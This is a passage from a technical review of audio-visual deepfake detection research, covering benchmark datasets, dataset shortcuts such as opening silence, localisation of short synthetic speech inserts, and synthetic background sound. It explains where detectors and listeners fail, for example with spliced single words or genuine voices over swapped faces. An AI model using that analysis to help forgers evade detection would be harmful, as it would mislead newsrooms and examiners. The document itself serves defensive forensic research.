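Another weakness of FakeAVCeleb is that its four groups differ in more than their labels. MOZAIC, which Raza and colleagues released in November 2026, avoids this by using every source clip in all four groups. Each of its 15,014 source pairs combines a real clip of one person with a recording of a second person of the same gender. The researchers make four versions from each pair, in which they keep the first person's picture and voice, replace only the voice, replace only the picture, or replace both. If a detector's answer changes between two versions, the altered stream must have caused the change.

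The collection has 137,745 clips of 1,000 people, each three or six seconds long, and nobody appears in both the training and the test clips. The researchers discarded fakes that failed checks of likeness, lip movement or picture quality, including 45% of the candidates from one generator. They found no earlier collection, including the large Omni-Fake collection from the same year, with both the four versions of each clip and a test of whether the speaker is the right person.

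Vocoding the real voices, the control described earlier, was necessary because in a pilot version, vocoder traces alone separated fake voices from real ones with an AUC of 83%. The control reduced the AUC to 50%.

Raza and colleagues ran the test clips through twelve general multimodal models, which accept text, pictures and sound, without training them for the task. Each model had to choose one of the four labels for each clip. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 35.6% correct. Random guessing would get 25%, but a model that always chose the label for a false picture alone would get about 34%, because those clips make up about a third of the test. An open model called Ola chose that label for 96% of clips and scored 32.5%.

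Gemini's answers did vary with the clip. Each row below shows how it labelled one kind of clip:

| True label | Answered "both real" | Answered "only sound fake" | Answered "only picture fake" | Answered "both fake" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both real | 70.3% | 2.1% | 23.7% | 4.0% |
| Only sound fake | 54.2% | 7.5% | 28.6% | 9.7% |
| Only picture fake | 31.1% | 10.1% | 43.6% | 15.2% |
| Both fake | 24.5% | 11.4% | 39.8% | 24.3% |

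Gemini correctly labelled 43.6% of the picture-only fakes and 7.5% of the voice-only fakes. It reported some manipulation in 46% of the voice-only fakes, compared with 30% of the fully real clips, so the fake voice did affect its answers. But it usually named the picture as the fake part.

Its labels for the voice also depended heavily on the picture. It labeled the voice fake in 25% of clips where only the picture was fake, but in just 17% of clips where only the voice was fake. An examiner who used these labels to decide which stream to inspect would often inspect the wrong one.

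To find out whether the models were using the sound, Raza and colleagues removed it for five of them. Accuracy changed by at most 3.5 percentage points, and rose for three of them. This is weak evidence that the models ignore the sound, because four of the five were close to guessing even with both streams, so their accuracy had little room to fall. The test did not include Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Two of the five gave more informative results. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged pictures with 64% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but its accuracy on voices was about 52% with or without the pictures. Adding the pictures lowered Qwen3-Omni's accuracy on voices from 58.6% to 51.8%.

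The models were no better at explaining fakes than at labeling them. When asked to describe what was fake in each stream, every open model scored below a fixed reply that both streams were real. Gemini 3.1 Pro described a swapped face in about half of all clips, including the real ones. A real reference clip of the person helped somewhat. Gemini then correctly judged both whether a face or voice was real and whether it belonged to that person 47.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

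### Training helps until the generator changes

Detectors trained on MOZAIC's clips do far better on the four-way question. The best was PE-AV, a network already trained to match sounds with video, which reached 98.4%. Qwen2.5-Omni, one of the twelve general models, rose from 19.6% to 83.4%. After training on explanations, it correctly described voices as real or fake 86.8% of the time, but pictures only 65.0% of the time. The general models' difficulty with fake voices therefore seems to come from a lack of relevant training rather than a limit on what they can process.

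HAVIC, a joint detector presented by Peng, Wang and colleagues in *Leave No Stone Unturned* (2026), reached 86.9%. It first trains only on genuine videos, learning to fill in hidden parts of each stream, match short stretches of sound with the pictures from the same moment, and predict the general content of one stream from the other. It then trains on labelled fakes, learning to classify each stream as well as the whole clip.

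Raza and colleagues then retrained the detectors without any clips from FaceFusion, the face-swapping program, and tested them on FaceFusion's fakes together with clips that had real pictures.

| Detector | Accuracy with FaceFusion in training | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| PE-AV | 98.6% | 78.3% |
| HAVIC | 79.5% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 78.9% | 56.4% |

HAVIC's 51.9% is about what a detector would score if it judged every voice correctly and missed every swapped face. Withholding either of the other two picture generators from training lowered PE-AV's score by less than one point. This small drop offers limited reassurance because both generators are versions of Wan2.2, so PE-AV still trained on one when the other was withheld.

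Nobody has run the equivalent test for voices on MOZAIC, because the collection has only one voice converter. The researchers acknowledge that this converter leaves a trace in the sound that vocoding the real voices does not remove. The trained detectors may be recognising that trace, in which case an unfamiliar converter could defeat them as FaceFusion did.

### When the original voice stays

A genuine voice can also make a fake picture harder to catch. For *BabelFake*, Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach (2026) recorded 496 consenting people on their own webcams, in five languages, and made about 380,000 fakes from the recordings using eleven methods for faking pictures and four voice cloners. Five of the picture methods appear in two versions, one with the speaker's original voice and one with a clone. No clip has a fake voice over an untouched picture, so the comparison is between clips where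 only the picture is fake and clips where both are.

The researchers tested existing detectors that had not been trained on BabelFake and asked 51 people to rate 1,036 of the videos. In this table, the detector columns give average AUC, and "viewers fooled" is the share of ratings in which a viewer judged a fake to be real or probably real.

| Picture method | Joint detectors: cloned voice | Joint detectors: original voice | Picture-only detectors: cloned voice | Picture-only detectors: original voice | Viewers fooled: cloned voice | Viewers fooled: original voice |
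|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonaLive | 80.7% | 78.8% | 69.5% | 70.0% | 7% | 27% |
| AvatarForcing | 78.9% | 74.0% | 76.0% | 68.4% | 48% | 43% |
| KeySync | 62.3% | 52.9% | 62.4% | 55.5% | 38% | 63% |
| MuseTalk | 78.7% | 75.2% | 82.9% | 79.4% | 41% | 50% |
| LatentSync | 73.1% | 58.6% | 74.7% | 60.3% | 27% | 67% |

Joint detectors did worse with the original voice than with a cloned one on all five methods. On KeySync, which redraws the mouth to match a sound track, they were barely better than guessing. Segna and colleagues suggest that joint detectors rely too much on whether the sound and picture are in sync. The results for SpeechForensics, which tests how well the lips match the speech, support this explanation. Its AUC on LatentSync, another mouth-redrawing program, fell from 82.3% with cloned voices to 49.3% with the original ones.

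That can't be the whole explanation, because picture-only detectors, which have no synchrony cue to lose, got worse too. On LatentSync they lost 14.4 points, compared with 14.6 for the joint detectors. Segna and colleagues suggest that cloned speech affects the quality of the picture the software generates from it. This seems plausible for lip re-synchronisation, because with the original speech the program only has to redraw movements the mouth was already making. A clone's timing is different, so the program has to make larger changes, which probably leave more flaws.

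Sound-only detectors averaged between 48% and 52% on each method that kept the original voice, as expected, since there was no fake audio to detect. But they averaged only 53% to 56% on cloned voices. Their results depended heavily on training data. The detector trained on DeepSpeak, a collection with modern voice clones, scored 64% to 70% on clones. The detector trained on MAVOS-DD, a multilingual collection, ranked clones as more genuine than real voices more often than not.

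The human results come from small samples, with only 23 to 30 rated videos for each original-voice figure. For LatentSync, viewers accepted 20 of 30, and the 95% confidence interval for the true share is about 49% to 81%, still well above the 27% for cloned voices. The differences for KeySync and PersonaLive also look too large to be chance, but those for MuseTalk and AvatarForcing do not, and the AvatarForcing difference is in the opposite direction.

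The published LatentSync figures also contain an error. They give an average rating of 3.17 for clips with the original voice, on a scale from 1 (real) to 4 (fake). If two-thirds of the ratings were 1 or 2, the average could not be higher than 2.67. An average of 2.17 would agree with the overall figure for LatentSync, so 3.17 is probably a typo and the 67% is probably correct.

People and detectors sometimes struggled with different fakes. Two face-swapping programs, CanonSwap and InSwapper, fooled viewers half the time, although joint detectors scored 77% and 72% on them. Viewers accepted 88% of the genuine videos. BabelFake cannot show how often people miss a cloned voice over untouched footage, as in the Trump video.

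### Why a detector with two inputs may use one

Training a detector to predict the correct label favors whichever cues are easiest to learn. In FakeAVCeleb, a rule based on the picture alone could correctly label all but 500 of roughly 20,000 clips. Training changes a network mainly in response to its remaining errors, so once the network has learned such a rule, those 500 clips provide almost the only training signal for using the sound.

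In the first version of DeepSpeak, every clip with a cloned voice also has altered lips, according to *DeepFake Doctor* (Klemt, Segna and Rohrbach, 2025). Every fake used to train a detector on this dataset could therefore be identified from the picture alone.

The sound can also be the dominant stream. When Raza and colleagues retrained every layer of HAVIC at their standard learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the network, it scored 66.2% on the four-way question, with almost no variation over five runs. A detector that judged every voice correctly and called every picture fake would score about 67% on these clips, and HAVIC may well have learned to do that. With adjustments a tenth as large, the same network reached 95.5%, so the low score came from how the researchers trained it rather than from its design.

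A detector may also use one stream for something unrelated to forgery. Boldisor and colleagues found such a shortcut in FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M, a collection of over a million videos in which the fakes contain short edits. The fully fake clips in FakeAVCeleb, and the clips with edits to both streams in AV-Deepfake1M, begin with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, while the real ones begin with background noise. The researchers suspect that the generated sound was slightly shorter than the video and that the gap was filled with silence, though they could not check.

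A rule that measures only this silence separates real from fake with an AUC above 98% on both collections. Boldisor and colleagues checked whether published detectors also relied on the silence by testing them before and after cutting the first 40 milliseconds from every clip, real and fake.

| Detector | FakeAVCeleb | FakeAVCeleb, trimmed | AV-Deepfake1M | AV-Deepfake1M, trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
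| Length of opening silence | 98.4% | 51.4% | 98.1% | 50.6% |
| RawNet2 (sound only) | 100.0% | 95.8% | 100.0% | 88.4% |
| MDS (joint) | 90.4% | 73.5% | 99.2% | 54.9% |
| AVAD (joint, trained on real clips) | 73.9% | 74.4% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

MDS is supposed to measure the mismatch between sound and picture. It seemed nearly perfect on AV-Deepfake1M, but cutting 40 milliseconds reduced it to close to guessing. RawNet2 also lost accuracy but kept much of it, so it must have learnt something about the voices as well as the silence. AVAD never saw a fake in training, so it could not have learnt to associate silence with fakery.

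The shortcut matters most for voice-only fakes. Klemt and colleagues found the silence in every FakeAVCeleb group with a false voice, and built a simple joint detector, SIMBA, to study its effect. One version reached an AUC of 99.98% on voice-only fakes, but trimming the clips lowered it to 53.7%. Without the trimmed test, joint detection would have appeared to solve the problem.

### Removing the shortcut

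Trimming the test clips exposes the problem, but fixing it requires better training. Klemt and colleagues started each training example at a random point in the video, so the opening silence was usually missing. Trimming then lowered the same version of SIMBA's score on voice-only fakes by just 1.25 points. Another version, which also used frames spaced further apart, scored 98.5% on them after trimming. So a joint detector can learn to recognise these voices when it can't rely on the opening silence. But FakeAVCeleb uses only one voice cloner, and SIMBA's training data already included that cloner's output in the fakes with both streams altered, so the result may not extend to other cloners.

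Another remedy is to train without any fakes. Boldisor and colleagues built AVH-Align, which learns from real videos how speech matches lip movements and flags clips where the match is poor. On AV-Deepfake1M it scored about 86% with or without trimming. A model with the same design but trained on labelled fakes dropped from 99.9% to 84.2% after trimming. In the examples the researchers plotted, this second model always marked the first frame as fake and gave the actual edits much lower scores.

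This remedy has since done poorly on BabelFake, where Segna and colleagues measured an AUC of 18.5% for AVH-Align, far below the 50% expected from guessing. It consistently rated sound and picture as better matched in the fakes than in the genuine recordings. Webcams often record the two slightly out of sync, and current lip software is good at matching them, so the fakes may really have been better aligned. Training on real clips keeps a detector from learning accidental differences between the real and fake clips in its training set, but real recordings elsewhere may still differ from the ones it was trained on.

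Researchers can also remove shortcuts before anyone trains a detector, but only the shortcuts they have thought to look for. Raza and colleagues gave every MOZAIC clip the same 50 milliseconds of opening silence, followed by a brief fade-in. A simple classifier that used the start of the sound had an AUC of 74% before this and their other adjustments, and 57% after them.

### Have joint detectors solved the problem?

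Two results support joint detectors. PE-AV scored 98.4% on MOZAIC, and the controls make it hard to attribute that score to a shortcut. In BabelFake, Segna and colleagues compared picture-only and joint versions of one detector, (B)RAVEn, and the joint version did better with both sets of training data, though only by one or two points. When trained on BabelFake itself, the joint version reached 95.5%, compared with 93.5% for the picture-only version and 80.0% for the sound-only version.

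Large general models can also become good detectors. Cao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Large Multimodal Models for Audio-Video Deepfake Detection*, trained Qwen 2.5 Omni to classify videos as real or fake. On the hardest part of MAVOS-DD, which has languages and generators missing from the training data, the model's accuracy rose from 32.3% to 85.1%. The best of three smaller detectors trained on the same collection reached 78.9%.

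Their detector, AV-LMMDetect, also scored 98.0% accuracy on FakeAVCeleb, with an AUC of 99.2%. These results are harder to interpret. If the test clips had the same share of fakes as the whole collection, answering "fake" every time would have given 97.5% accuracy. Cao and colleagues report no tests on trimmed clips or with one stream removed, so it is unclear how much the detector used each stream. It also gives each clip a single label, "real" or "fake", as in the Deepfake Detection Challenge.

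Comparisons between joint and picture-only detectors on FakeAVCeleb are also shaky because reported results for the same detector differ widely. Cao and colleagues list an AUC of 82.4% for LipForensics, a picture-only detector, well below the best joint detectors. Klemt and colleagues used the same proportions of training and test clips from the collection but list 99.8% for LipForensics, level with the best joint detectors. The two groups must have trained or tested it differently. Whether joint detectors have any lead on this collection depends on which figure is right.

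When Klemt and colleagues trained detectors on one collection and tested them on another, two picture-only detectors beat the joint ones on average, even though the researchers gave the picture-only detectors just 50% for voice-only fakes, which they cannot detect. The average covers many kinds of false picture but only one group of voice-only fakes, so it favours detectors that specialise in faces. A newsroom that mostly receives cloned voices over old footage would rank the same detectors very differently.

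It is also unclear how much of the joint detectors' success depends on analysing both streams together. Each half of the four-way label describes one stream, so two separate detectors could produce the full label. In MOZAIC, a picture-only detector called DFD-HR identified how the pictures were made with 99.9% accuracy after training on the same generators. Raza and colleagues did not pair it with an equally good voice detector and compare the pair with PE-AV. Doing so on faces and voices from unfamiliar generators would show whether a joint detector gains anything from having both streams.

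## Short synthetic passages in a genuine recording

In most of the fakes discussed so far, the false voice or face lasts for the whole clip. But a forger who wants to change what someone said may need to replace only a fraction of a second. Inserting "not" into "I will sign the agreement" reverses the promise, and changing "fifteen" to "fifty" more than triples a sum. The false word is easier to believe because the other words are genuine, as are the speaker's accent, breathing and surroundings.

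The replaced part can even be shorter than a word, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) point out in *The PartialSpoof Database and Countermeasures for the Detection of Short Fake Speech*. A synthetic vowel turns "bat" into "bet" or "but". A forger who knows phonetics could turn a "b" into a "d" by replacing only the brief transition into the next vowel. Deleting a word can do as much damage, and it leaves no synthetic speech to detect.

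### Why averaging hides a short passage

Suppose a detector divides a ten-second clip into 200 windows of 50 milliseconds, scores each one, and averages the scores. Synthetic windows score 0.9 and genuine ones 0.1. If half a second is fake, ten windows score 0.9 and 190 score 0.1, so the average is 0.14, compared with 0.10 for a wholly genuine clip. Averages for real clips probably vary by more than 0.04, so no threshold would separate the two reliably. In a one-minute clip, the same half-second would raise the average by less than 0.01.

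Taking the highest score instead of the average finds the passage, because the clip then scores 0.9. But any genuine window can now cause a false alarm. If each window does so 0.1% of the time and the errors are independent, the detector flags about 18% of genuine ten-second clips (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰) and about 70% of genuine one-minute clips. To keep the rate for ten-second clips at 5%, each window could cause a false alarm only about once in 3,900 times.

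One compromise is to flag a clip only if two neighbouring windows both score high. If errors were independent, this rule would wrongly flag about 0.02% of genuine ten-second clips. Real errors cluster because neighbouring windows contain similar sound, so the improvement would be smaller. The detector would also miss synthetic passages too short to fill two windows.

In *Half-Truth* (2021), Yi, Bai and colleagues trained a small neural network on wholly real and wholly fake clips to give each clip one label, real or fake. Its equal error rate (EER) was 0.11% on wholly fake clips but 38.12% on clips with one replaced word or name. *An Initial Investigation for Detecting Partially Spoofed Audio* (2021) reports a substantial drop in reliability for English speech too. When Yi and colleagues added partly fake clips to the training data, the EER on such clips fell to 2.90%. A detector that gives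 one label per clip can therefore be trained to detect short fake passages, at least when the same software made the training and test fakes.

### Three collections of partly fake speech

Yi and colleagues' collection, also called Half-Truth, starts from Mandarin sentences that speakers read in a quiet room. In each sentence, the researchers swapped one person, place, organisation or time for another, or replaced one word that expresses an attitude with its opposite. Because isolated synthetic words sound less natural, they synthesised the whole new sentence, then cut out the new word and pasted it over the original word in the recording. About 18% of the sound in the test clips is fake, judging by error figures in Luong, Rimon and colleagues' *Robust Localization of Partially Fake Speech* (2025).

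The PartialSpoof dataset, which Zhang and colleagues first released in 2021, swaps speech without regard to its meaning. Software found stretches of speech in real and synthetic recordings of the same speaker, swapped randomly chosen stretches of similar length, and joined them where the sound waves fitted together best. Clips last about 3.4 seconds on average. The published statistics imply that around 43% of an altered test clip is synthetic, far more than a forger would need to insert the word "not".

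Luong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *LlamaPartialSpoof*, designed their collection from the forger's point of view. They had the language model Llama 3 alter sentences that people had read aloud. In one, it replaced "proceeded to overhaul" with "failed to touch." They used six speech generators to produce the new sentences, then spliced the changed words into the genuine recordings with crossfades, in which one piece fades out over 30 to 80 milliseconds while the next fades in. The fake passages average 0.95 seconds and range from 0.03 to 24.72 seconds.

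### Scoring each window

Localisation means finding the altered part of a recording. The most common method scores short windows, usually 20 milliseconds long. A neural network pretrained on large amounts of speech turns each window into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding sound, and a smaller network converts each list into a score. The method then flags windows that score above a threshold and joins consecutive ones into passages.

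Researchers usually pool the windows from all the test clips and calculate one EER. Ye, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary and Intra-Segment Learning for Partial Audio Deepfake Localization*, reached 2.52% on PartialSpoof and 0.07% on Half-Truth. During training, their network also learns to detect changes between real and fake speech and to classify whole stretches at once. Without these two tasks, its EER on PartialSpoof was 2.86%, so most of its accuracy comes from the basic method.

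The window length affects these figures. BAM, an earlier window scorer, has an EER of 3.58% on PartialSpoof with 160-millisecond windows and 5.20% with 20-millisecond ones. Ye and colleagues used 160-millisecond windows on PartialSpoof, so their result is not comparable with results at 20 milliseconds.

A detector with a low window EER can also miss many fake passages or flag many passages wrongly. Kuhlmann, Werning and colleagues (2026), in *Speech Quality-Based Localization of Low-Quality Speech and Text-to-Speech Synthesis Artefacts*, scored BAM by passage instead of by window. They accepted a detection if at least 70% of it was fake, and counted a fake passage as found if accepted detections covered at least 30% of it. Precision, the share of detections accepted, was 69.1%, and recall, the share of fake passages found, was 76.2%. When they raised the required coverage to half of each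 passage, recall dropped to 50.6%.

Very short fake passages can have little effect on the window EER because they fill so few windows. In *Temporal Anchors and Editing Sensitivity in Partial Speech Spoofing*, Su, Cao and colleagues (2026) compared a detector that scores each 20-millisecond window with one that gives each word a single score. On PartialSpoof, the window scorer had an EER of 11.1% and the word scorer 12.5%. But among fake passages shorter than a tenth of a second, the window scorer found 61% and the word scorer only 12%.

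Su and colleagues counted a passage as found if its intersection over union was at least 50%. This is the time the true and predicted passages share, divided by the total time they cover together. If the fake speech runs from 2.0 to 2.5 seconds and the detector marks 2.1 to 2.7, they share 0.4 seconds out of 0.7, or 57%.

### Predicting where a passage starts and ends

Fixed windows are poorly suited to speech. Suppose a fake word starts at 1.013 seconds. The window from 1.00 to 1.02 seconds contains only 7 milliseconds of it, but usually gets the same "fake" label as a window that is entirely synthetic. A detector that scores whole windows cannot place the start at 1.013 seconds, and its measured accuracy depends on the window length. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spoof Localization as Boundary Regression*, avoid these problems by training a network to predict exact start and end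 times.

The network turns the recording into lists of numbers, one for every 20 milliseconds. It then merges neighbouring lists into coarser versions, with steps of up to 640 milliseconds, to handle both short and long passages. At each position, it scores how likely a fake passage is and estimates how far away the start and end are. For the start, it assigns a probability to the current position and each of the 16 before it, then averages their distances, weighted by probability. If it gives a 50% probability to three steps back and 50% to four, the estimate is 3.5 steps, or 70 milliseconds in the finest version. A correction then adjusts the estimate by up to half a step.

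The program merges near-duplicate proposals and can discard all of them if a separate score indicates that the whole clip is genuine. In this table of PartialSpoof results, range EER measures errors by exact duration instead of by window. The start and end errors are average distances from the true times, and "passages matched" uses the 50% overlap rule.

| Method | Window EER | Range EER | Start error | End error | Passages matched |
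|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary prediction | 5.00% | 5.55% | 8.7 ms | 9.3 ms | 94.5% |
| Window scores from the same network | 5.89% | 6.36% | 14.2 ms | 17.9 ms | 78.9% |
| Earlier window scorer, rebuilt | 15.57% | 16.07% | 13.9 ms | 15.2 ms | 69.0% |

The first two methods have similar EERs, but boundary prediction matches many more passages. Part of that lead may come from the scoring. Xiao and colleagues compare each true passage with the closest proposal, and their program can keep up to 100 proposals per clip. Wrong proposals among the rest do not lower the matched share.

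Precise timing also exposed an error in another collection, PartialEdit. Detectors trained on it placed the ends of passages much less accurately than the starts. Xiao and colleagues compared the edited files with the originals and found that the published start times were right for 92% of files, but the end times were right for only 37%. After they corrected the times, window EERs fell from over 7% to about 1% or less.

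Rimon, Gal and Permuter (2026), in *Split and Conquer Partial Deepfake Speech*, divide the task between two networks. The first looks for transitions between real and fake speech, the program cuts the recording there, and the second classifies each piece. Each piece should then be entirely real or entirely fake, but if the first network misses a transition, the second has to classify a mixed piece, and dilution becomes a problem again. Xiao and colleagues list the method's window EER on PartialSpoof as 6.55%.

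A detector can also look for a change of source without training on spliced recordings. In *Forensic Similarity for Speech Deepfakes*, Negroni, Salvi and colleagues (2026) compare each half-second of sound with the next and flag a clip if the two seem to come from different sources. Their method achieved an AUC of 80% on PartialSpoof clips from familiar generators and 69% on a test set that included unfamiliar ones.

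### Unfamiliar recordings

All these detectors do much worse on collections they were not trained on. Ye and colleagues' detector went from 2.52% on PartialSpoof to 37.10% on LlamaPartialSpoof, although the second figure is for shorter windows. The systems that Xiao and colleagues compared had EERs between 24% and 45% on LlamaPartialSpoof. When Xiao and colleagues trained their own network on part of that collection, its EER on all the test clips fell to between 1.3% and 2.9%, depending on which output they used. The training clips presumably came from the same six generators as the test clips, so this does not show how the network would handle a different generator.

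Even an EER of 40% can make a detector look better than it would be in use, because researchers choose a new threshold for each collection after seeing the correct labels. Luong, Rimon and colleagues show this with CFPRF, a detector that scores windows and then refines the edges of each passage. Its EER threshold was 0.09 on PartialSpoof, 0.88 on LlamaPartialSpoof and 0.97 on Half-Truth. An operator with new recordings has to pick one threshold in advance. At 0.5, CFPRF caught 99% of the fake windows in Half-Truth, but three-quarters of the windows it flagged were genuine.

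A detector can flag a partly fake recording but wrongly label it as entirely fake. *Half-Truth Audio Detection and Localisation* (2026) describes a detector that sorts clips into real, fake and half-true. On 8,838 partly fake clips from Half-Truth, which it had not trained on, it labelled 50.4% half-true, 32.6% fake and 16.9% real. An earlier version labelled only 3.2% half-true and most of the rest fake. Someone who relied on that version would have dismissed many recordings in which nearly every word was genuine.

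Detectors may also miss clues that seem obvious. One generator in LlamaPartialSpoof produces only one woman's voice, so its passages often change the speaker mid-sentence. These clips were among the hardest for a detector trained on PartialSpoof. Luong, Li and colleagues take this as a sign that such detectors do not check for a change of speaker.

### Short edits in sound and picture

When a forger replaces a word in a video, the lips may have to change too. *Do You Really Mean That?* (2022) introduced LAV-DF, a collection of 136,304 videos with short edits that reverse the sentiment of what the speaker says. A fixed set of rules replaced words with their opposites, one program cloned the voice, and another redrew the mouth. Some clips have changes in only the sound or only the picture. About 70% of the videos last less than ten seconds, according to *Next-Frame Feature Prediction for Multimodal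 Deepfake Detection and Temporal Localization* (2025).

For *AV-Deepfake1M*, Cai, Hayat and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT choose words to replace, delete or insert, and used better generators. *MG-RWKV* (2026) notes that the resulting edits have less abrupt boundaries than those in LAV-DF and closely resemble the surrounding genuine material.

The usual measure for these collections is average precision (AP). The detector ranks its predicted passages by confidence, and a prediction counts as correct if its intersection over union with the true passage reaches a chosen level. AP then averages precision as recall rises down the ranking. For a half-second passage, a 95% level allows a total timing error of about 25 milliseconds, less than one frame of ordinary video.

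On LAV-DF, *EVAS* (2026) reports an AP of 88.63% at the 95% level, compared with 37.61% for the best earlier method in its comparison. On AV-Deepfake1M, its AP averaged over several levels was 70.20%. *Word-Anchored Temporal Forgery Localization* (2026) also reports outperforming earlier methods on both collections, by classifying each word as real or fake instead of predicting boundaries. Scoring by word suits these collections because their creators made the edits word by word. In PartialSpoof, where the edits don't follow word boundaries, it missed most of the shortest passages.

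*AV-Deepfake1M++* (Cai, Chuchra and colleagues, 2025) made the task harder. Its 2.05 million clips come from three sources, including interviews, TED talks and online conversations. The researchers used a language model to plan edits meant to reverse the meaning of each statement, and several programs to generate the altered voices and lip movements. Where they deleted a word, they kept only the background noise. They also damaged many clips in ways common online. The training clips have problems such as blur, echo and heavy compression, while the test clips have others, such as dropped frames and stuttering sound.

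In a 2025 competition on this collection, the best entry at judging whole clips had an AUC of 97.83%. Finding the edits was harder. The best localisation entry had an AP of 77.94% at the 50% level but only 34.27% at the 95% level. BA-TFD+, a detector from *Glitch in the Matrix* (2023), had reached 96.30% at the 50% level on LAV-DF but reached only 14.01% on this collection, even after training on it.

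### Do detectors find synthesis or editing?

Dropped frames, stuttering sound and ordinary editing all create sudden jumps in genuine recordings. A radio producer who cuts a cough out of an interview, for example, leaves a join between two pieces of real speech. In PartialSpoof, however, only the altered clips have such joins, so a detector can do well on it by finding joins without checking whether the speech beside them is synthetic.

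Tests on LlamaPartialSpoof suggest this happens. A detector trained on PartialSpoof had an EER of 22.80% on clips in which less than a fifth of the words were fake, and 11.12% when about half were. Dilution explains that difference. But the EER rose to 19.42% when more than four-fifths of the words were fake, and it was about 32% on wholly fake clips. Both groups should be the easiest for a detector of synthetic speech, but they have few or no joins and little contrast with genuine speech.

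Su and colleagues tested the question directly. They inserted 400 milliseconds of speech into genuine recordings, using either real or synthetic speech from the same speaker. A detector of synthesis should flag only the second kind. They compared a detector trained on PartialSpoof alone with one that had also trained on both kinds of splice. The thresholds came from separate PartialSpoof clips. These are the results for 500 cases from 48 speakers:

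| Training | False alarms on unedited speech | False alarms on genuine splices | Synthetic speech missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PartialSpoof alone | 2.89% | 25.63% | 8.98% |
| With both kinds of splice added | 2.38% | 5.48% | 22.31% |

Splicing in real speech raised the first detector's false-alarm rate almost ninefold, so it was clearly responding to editing. It was also responding to something besides editing, since it flagged synthetic insertions far more often than real ones. Training on splices removed most of the extra false alarms, but the detector then missed more than twice as much synthetic speech.

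Those extra misses depend on the threshold. With a stricter threshold, set for 1% false alarms on the separate clips, misses rose only from 33.90% to 35.01%, a difference that could easily be chance. In another 200 cases from LlamaPartialSpoof, the extra training again reduced false alarms on genuine splices, but the increase in misses was too uncertain to confirm.

The extra training also made the detector better at ranking synthetic insertions above genuine ones, raising the AUC from 90.5% to 93.5%. This suggests that more fakes fell below the threshold because the detector gave lower scores overall. An operator could catch some of them by lowering the threshold.

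Ignoring joins is not always desirable. The misleading Obama video consisted entirely of real speech, so a detector that had learned to accept joins between genuine clips would not flag it. Forensic examiners therefore look for joins whether the audio on either side is real or synthetic. Separate results for editing and synthesis would serve a newsroom better than a single score, which cannot distinguish a trimmed cough from a synthetic word.

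### What listeners notice

People also struggle to find short synthetic passages. Erscoi and Kinnunen (2026), in *I Hear, Therefore I Trust*, asked 47 native English speakers in the United States to mark anything that sounded artificial in 20 clips. Ten clips were partly synthetic, five wholly synthetic and five genuine. Participants could replay the clips as often as they liked. The researchers divided each clip into 0.2-second windows and checked which ones participants had marked.

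In the partly synthetic clips, participants marked 29.3% of the synthetic windows and 11.4% of the genuine ones. They marked only 3.6% of windows in the genuine clips, so a synthetic passage may make listeners suspicious of the genuine speech around it. But the researchers extended each mark by 0.2 seconds at each end to allow for reaction time, which would make some correct marks overlap neighbouring genuine speech.

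Participants did even worse on the wholly synthetic clips, where they marked 8.3% of the windows. Genuine speech in the same clip seems to help listeners by giving them something to compare the fake speech with.

The participants' combined marks put eight of the ten partly synthetic clips in the right category, but that category was broad. It included any clip with marks covering some part of it, up to 70%, and all five wholly synthetic clips ended up there too. Participants were also overconfident, with an average confidence of 71.5%, while their combined verdicts were right for 60% of the clips. The researchers randomly labelled some clips as coming from a verified source, but the label made no reliable difference to accuracy.

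The study used only 20 clips, so other voices and generators could give different results. Its participants also knew that some of the speech might be fake and had unlimited time to look for it. People who hear one altered word in a news clip have no such warning and would probably notice it less often.

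## Genuine speech in a synthetic setting

A forger can leave the speech in a real recording unchanged and replace only the background sound. Unlike a swapped word, a synthetic background overlaps the genuine speech, so splitting the recording into time segments cannot separate the two.

Background sound helps listeners work out where and when someone spoke, and who else was there. In *MixedTruth*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) call the misuse of background sound "context falsification". For example, if a minister told a joke at a dinner, software could add the sound of mourners so that she appeared to have told it at a funeral. Listeners would be right about who spoke and what she said, but wrong about the place, the occasion and perhaps the date. Comparing the voice with other recordings of her would make the forgery more convincing, because the voice is really hers.

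Identity falsification is the opposite case: a cloned voice plays over a believable setting. If the background was recorded in a real room, listeners may be right about the room but wrong about the speaker. A clone with no room sound can arouse suspicion, as the fake Pope's did, but adding café chatter and traffic can make it sound like an ordinary phone call. An invented setting could also mislead forensic examiners, who use background sound as evidence.

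### The ESDD challenges

Synthetic background sound is fairly easy to detect when nobody is talking over it. *The First Environmental Sound Deepfake Detection Challenge* (Yin, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams built detectors to tell real four-second recordings of streets, alarms and other sounds from generated ones. The best entry had an equal error rate (EER) of 0.30% on sounds from generators missing from its training data, and two teams reached 0.25% on sounds generated to match videos. The organisers' own systems had EERs between 12% and 16%.

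The second challenge, ESDD2, added speech. Its dataset, CompSpoofV2, has more than 250,000 clips and extends a smaller collection from *CompSpoof* (2025). *ESDD2* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) divides the clips into five classes. One contains original recordings, and the other four contain artificial mixtures, one for each combination of genuine or synthetic speech with genuine or synthetic background. Like the false pairings described earlier, the mixtures of genuine speech with genuine sound from another recording have no synthetic parts.

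The organisers ranked teams by macro-F1. For each class, F1 combines precision *P* with recall *R*, here counted over clips instead of passages:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

With 90% precision and 60% recall, F1 is 72%. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the five classes, so small classes count as much as large ones.

In *Overview of ESDD2*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026) report that the winning team scored 87.75%, the next four teams scored between 78% and 83%, and the organisers' baseline scored 63.27%. The baseline had scored 94.62% on validation clips, which came from the same sources as its training data. The test clips included newly generated sounds, which probably explains much of the drop.

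It is less clear which class was hardest. *EnvTriCascade* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which describes the system that came second, reports that genuine speech over a synthetic background was harder to detect reliably on validation clips than synthetic speech over a genuine background. Backgrounds are usually quieter, so speech can mask their traces of synthesis. The baseline's test results also suggest that backgrounds are harder, with an EER of 42.8%, compared with 19.8% for speech.

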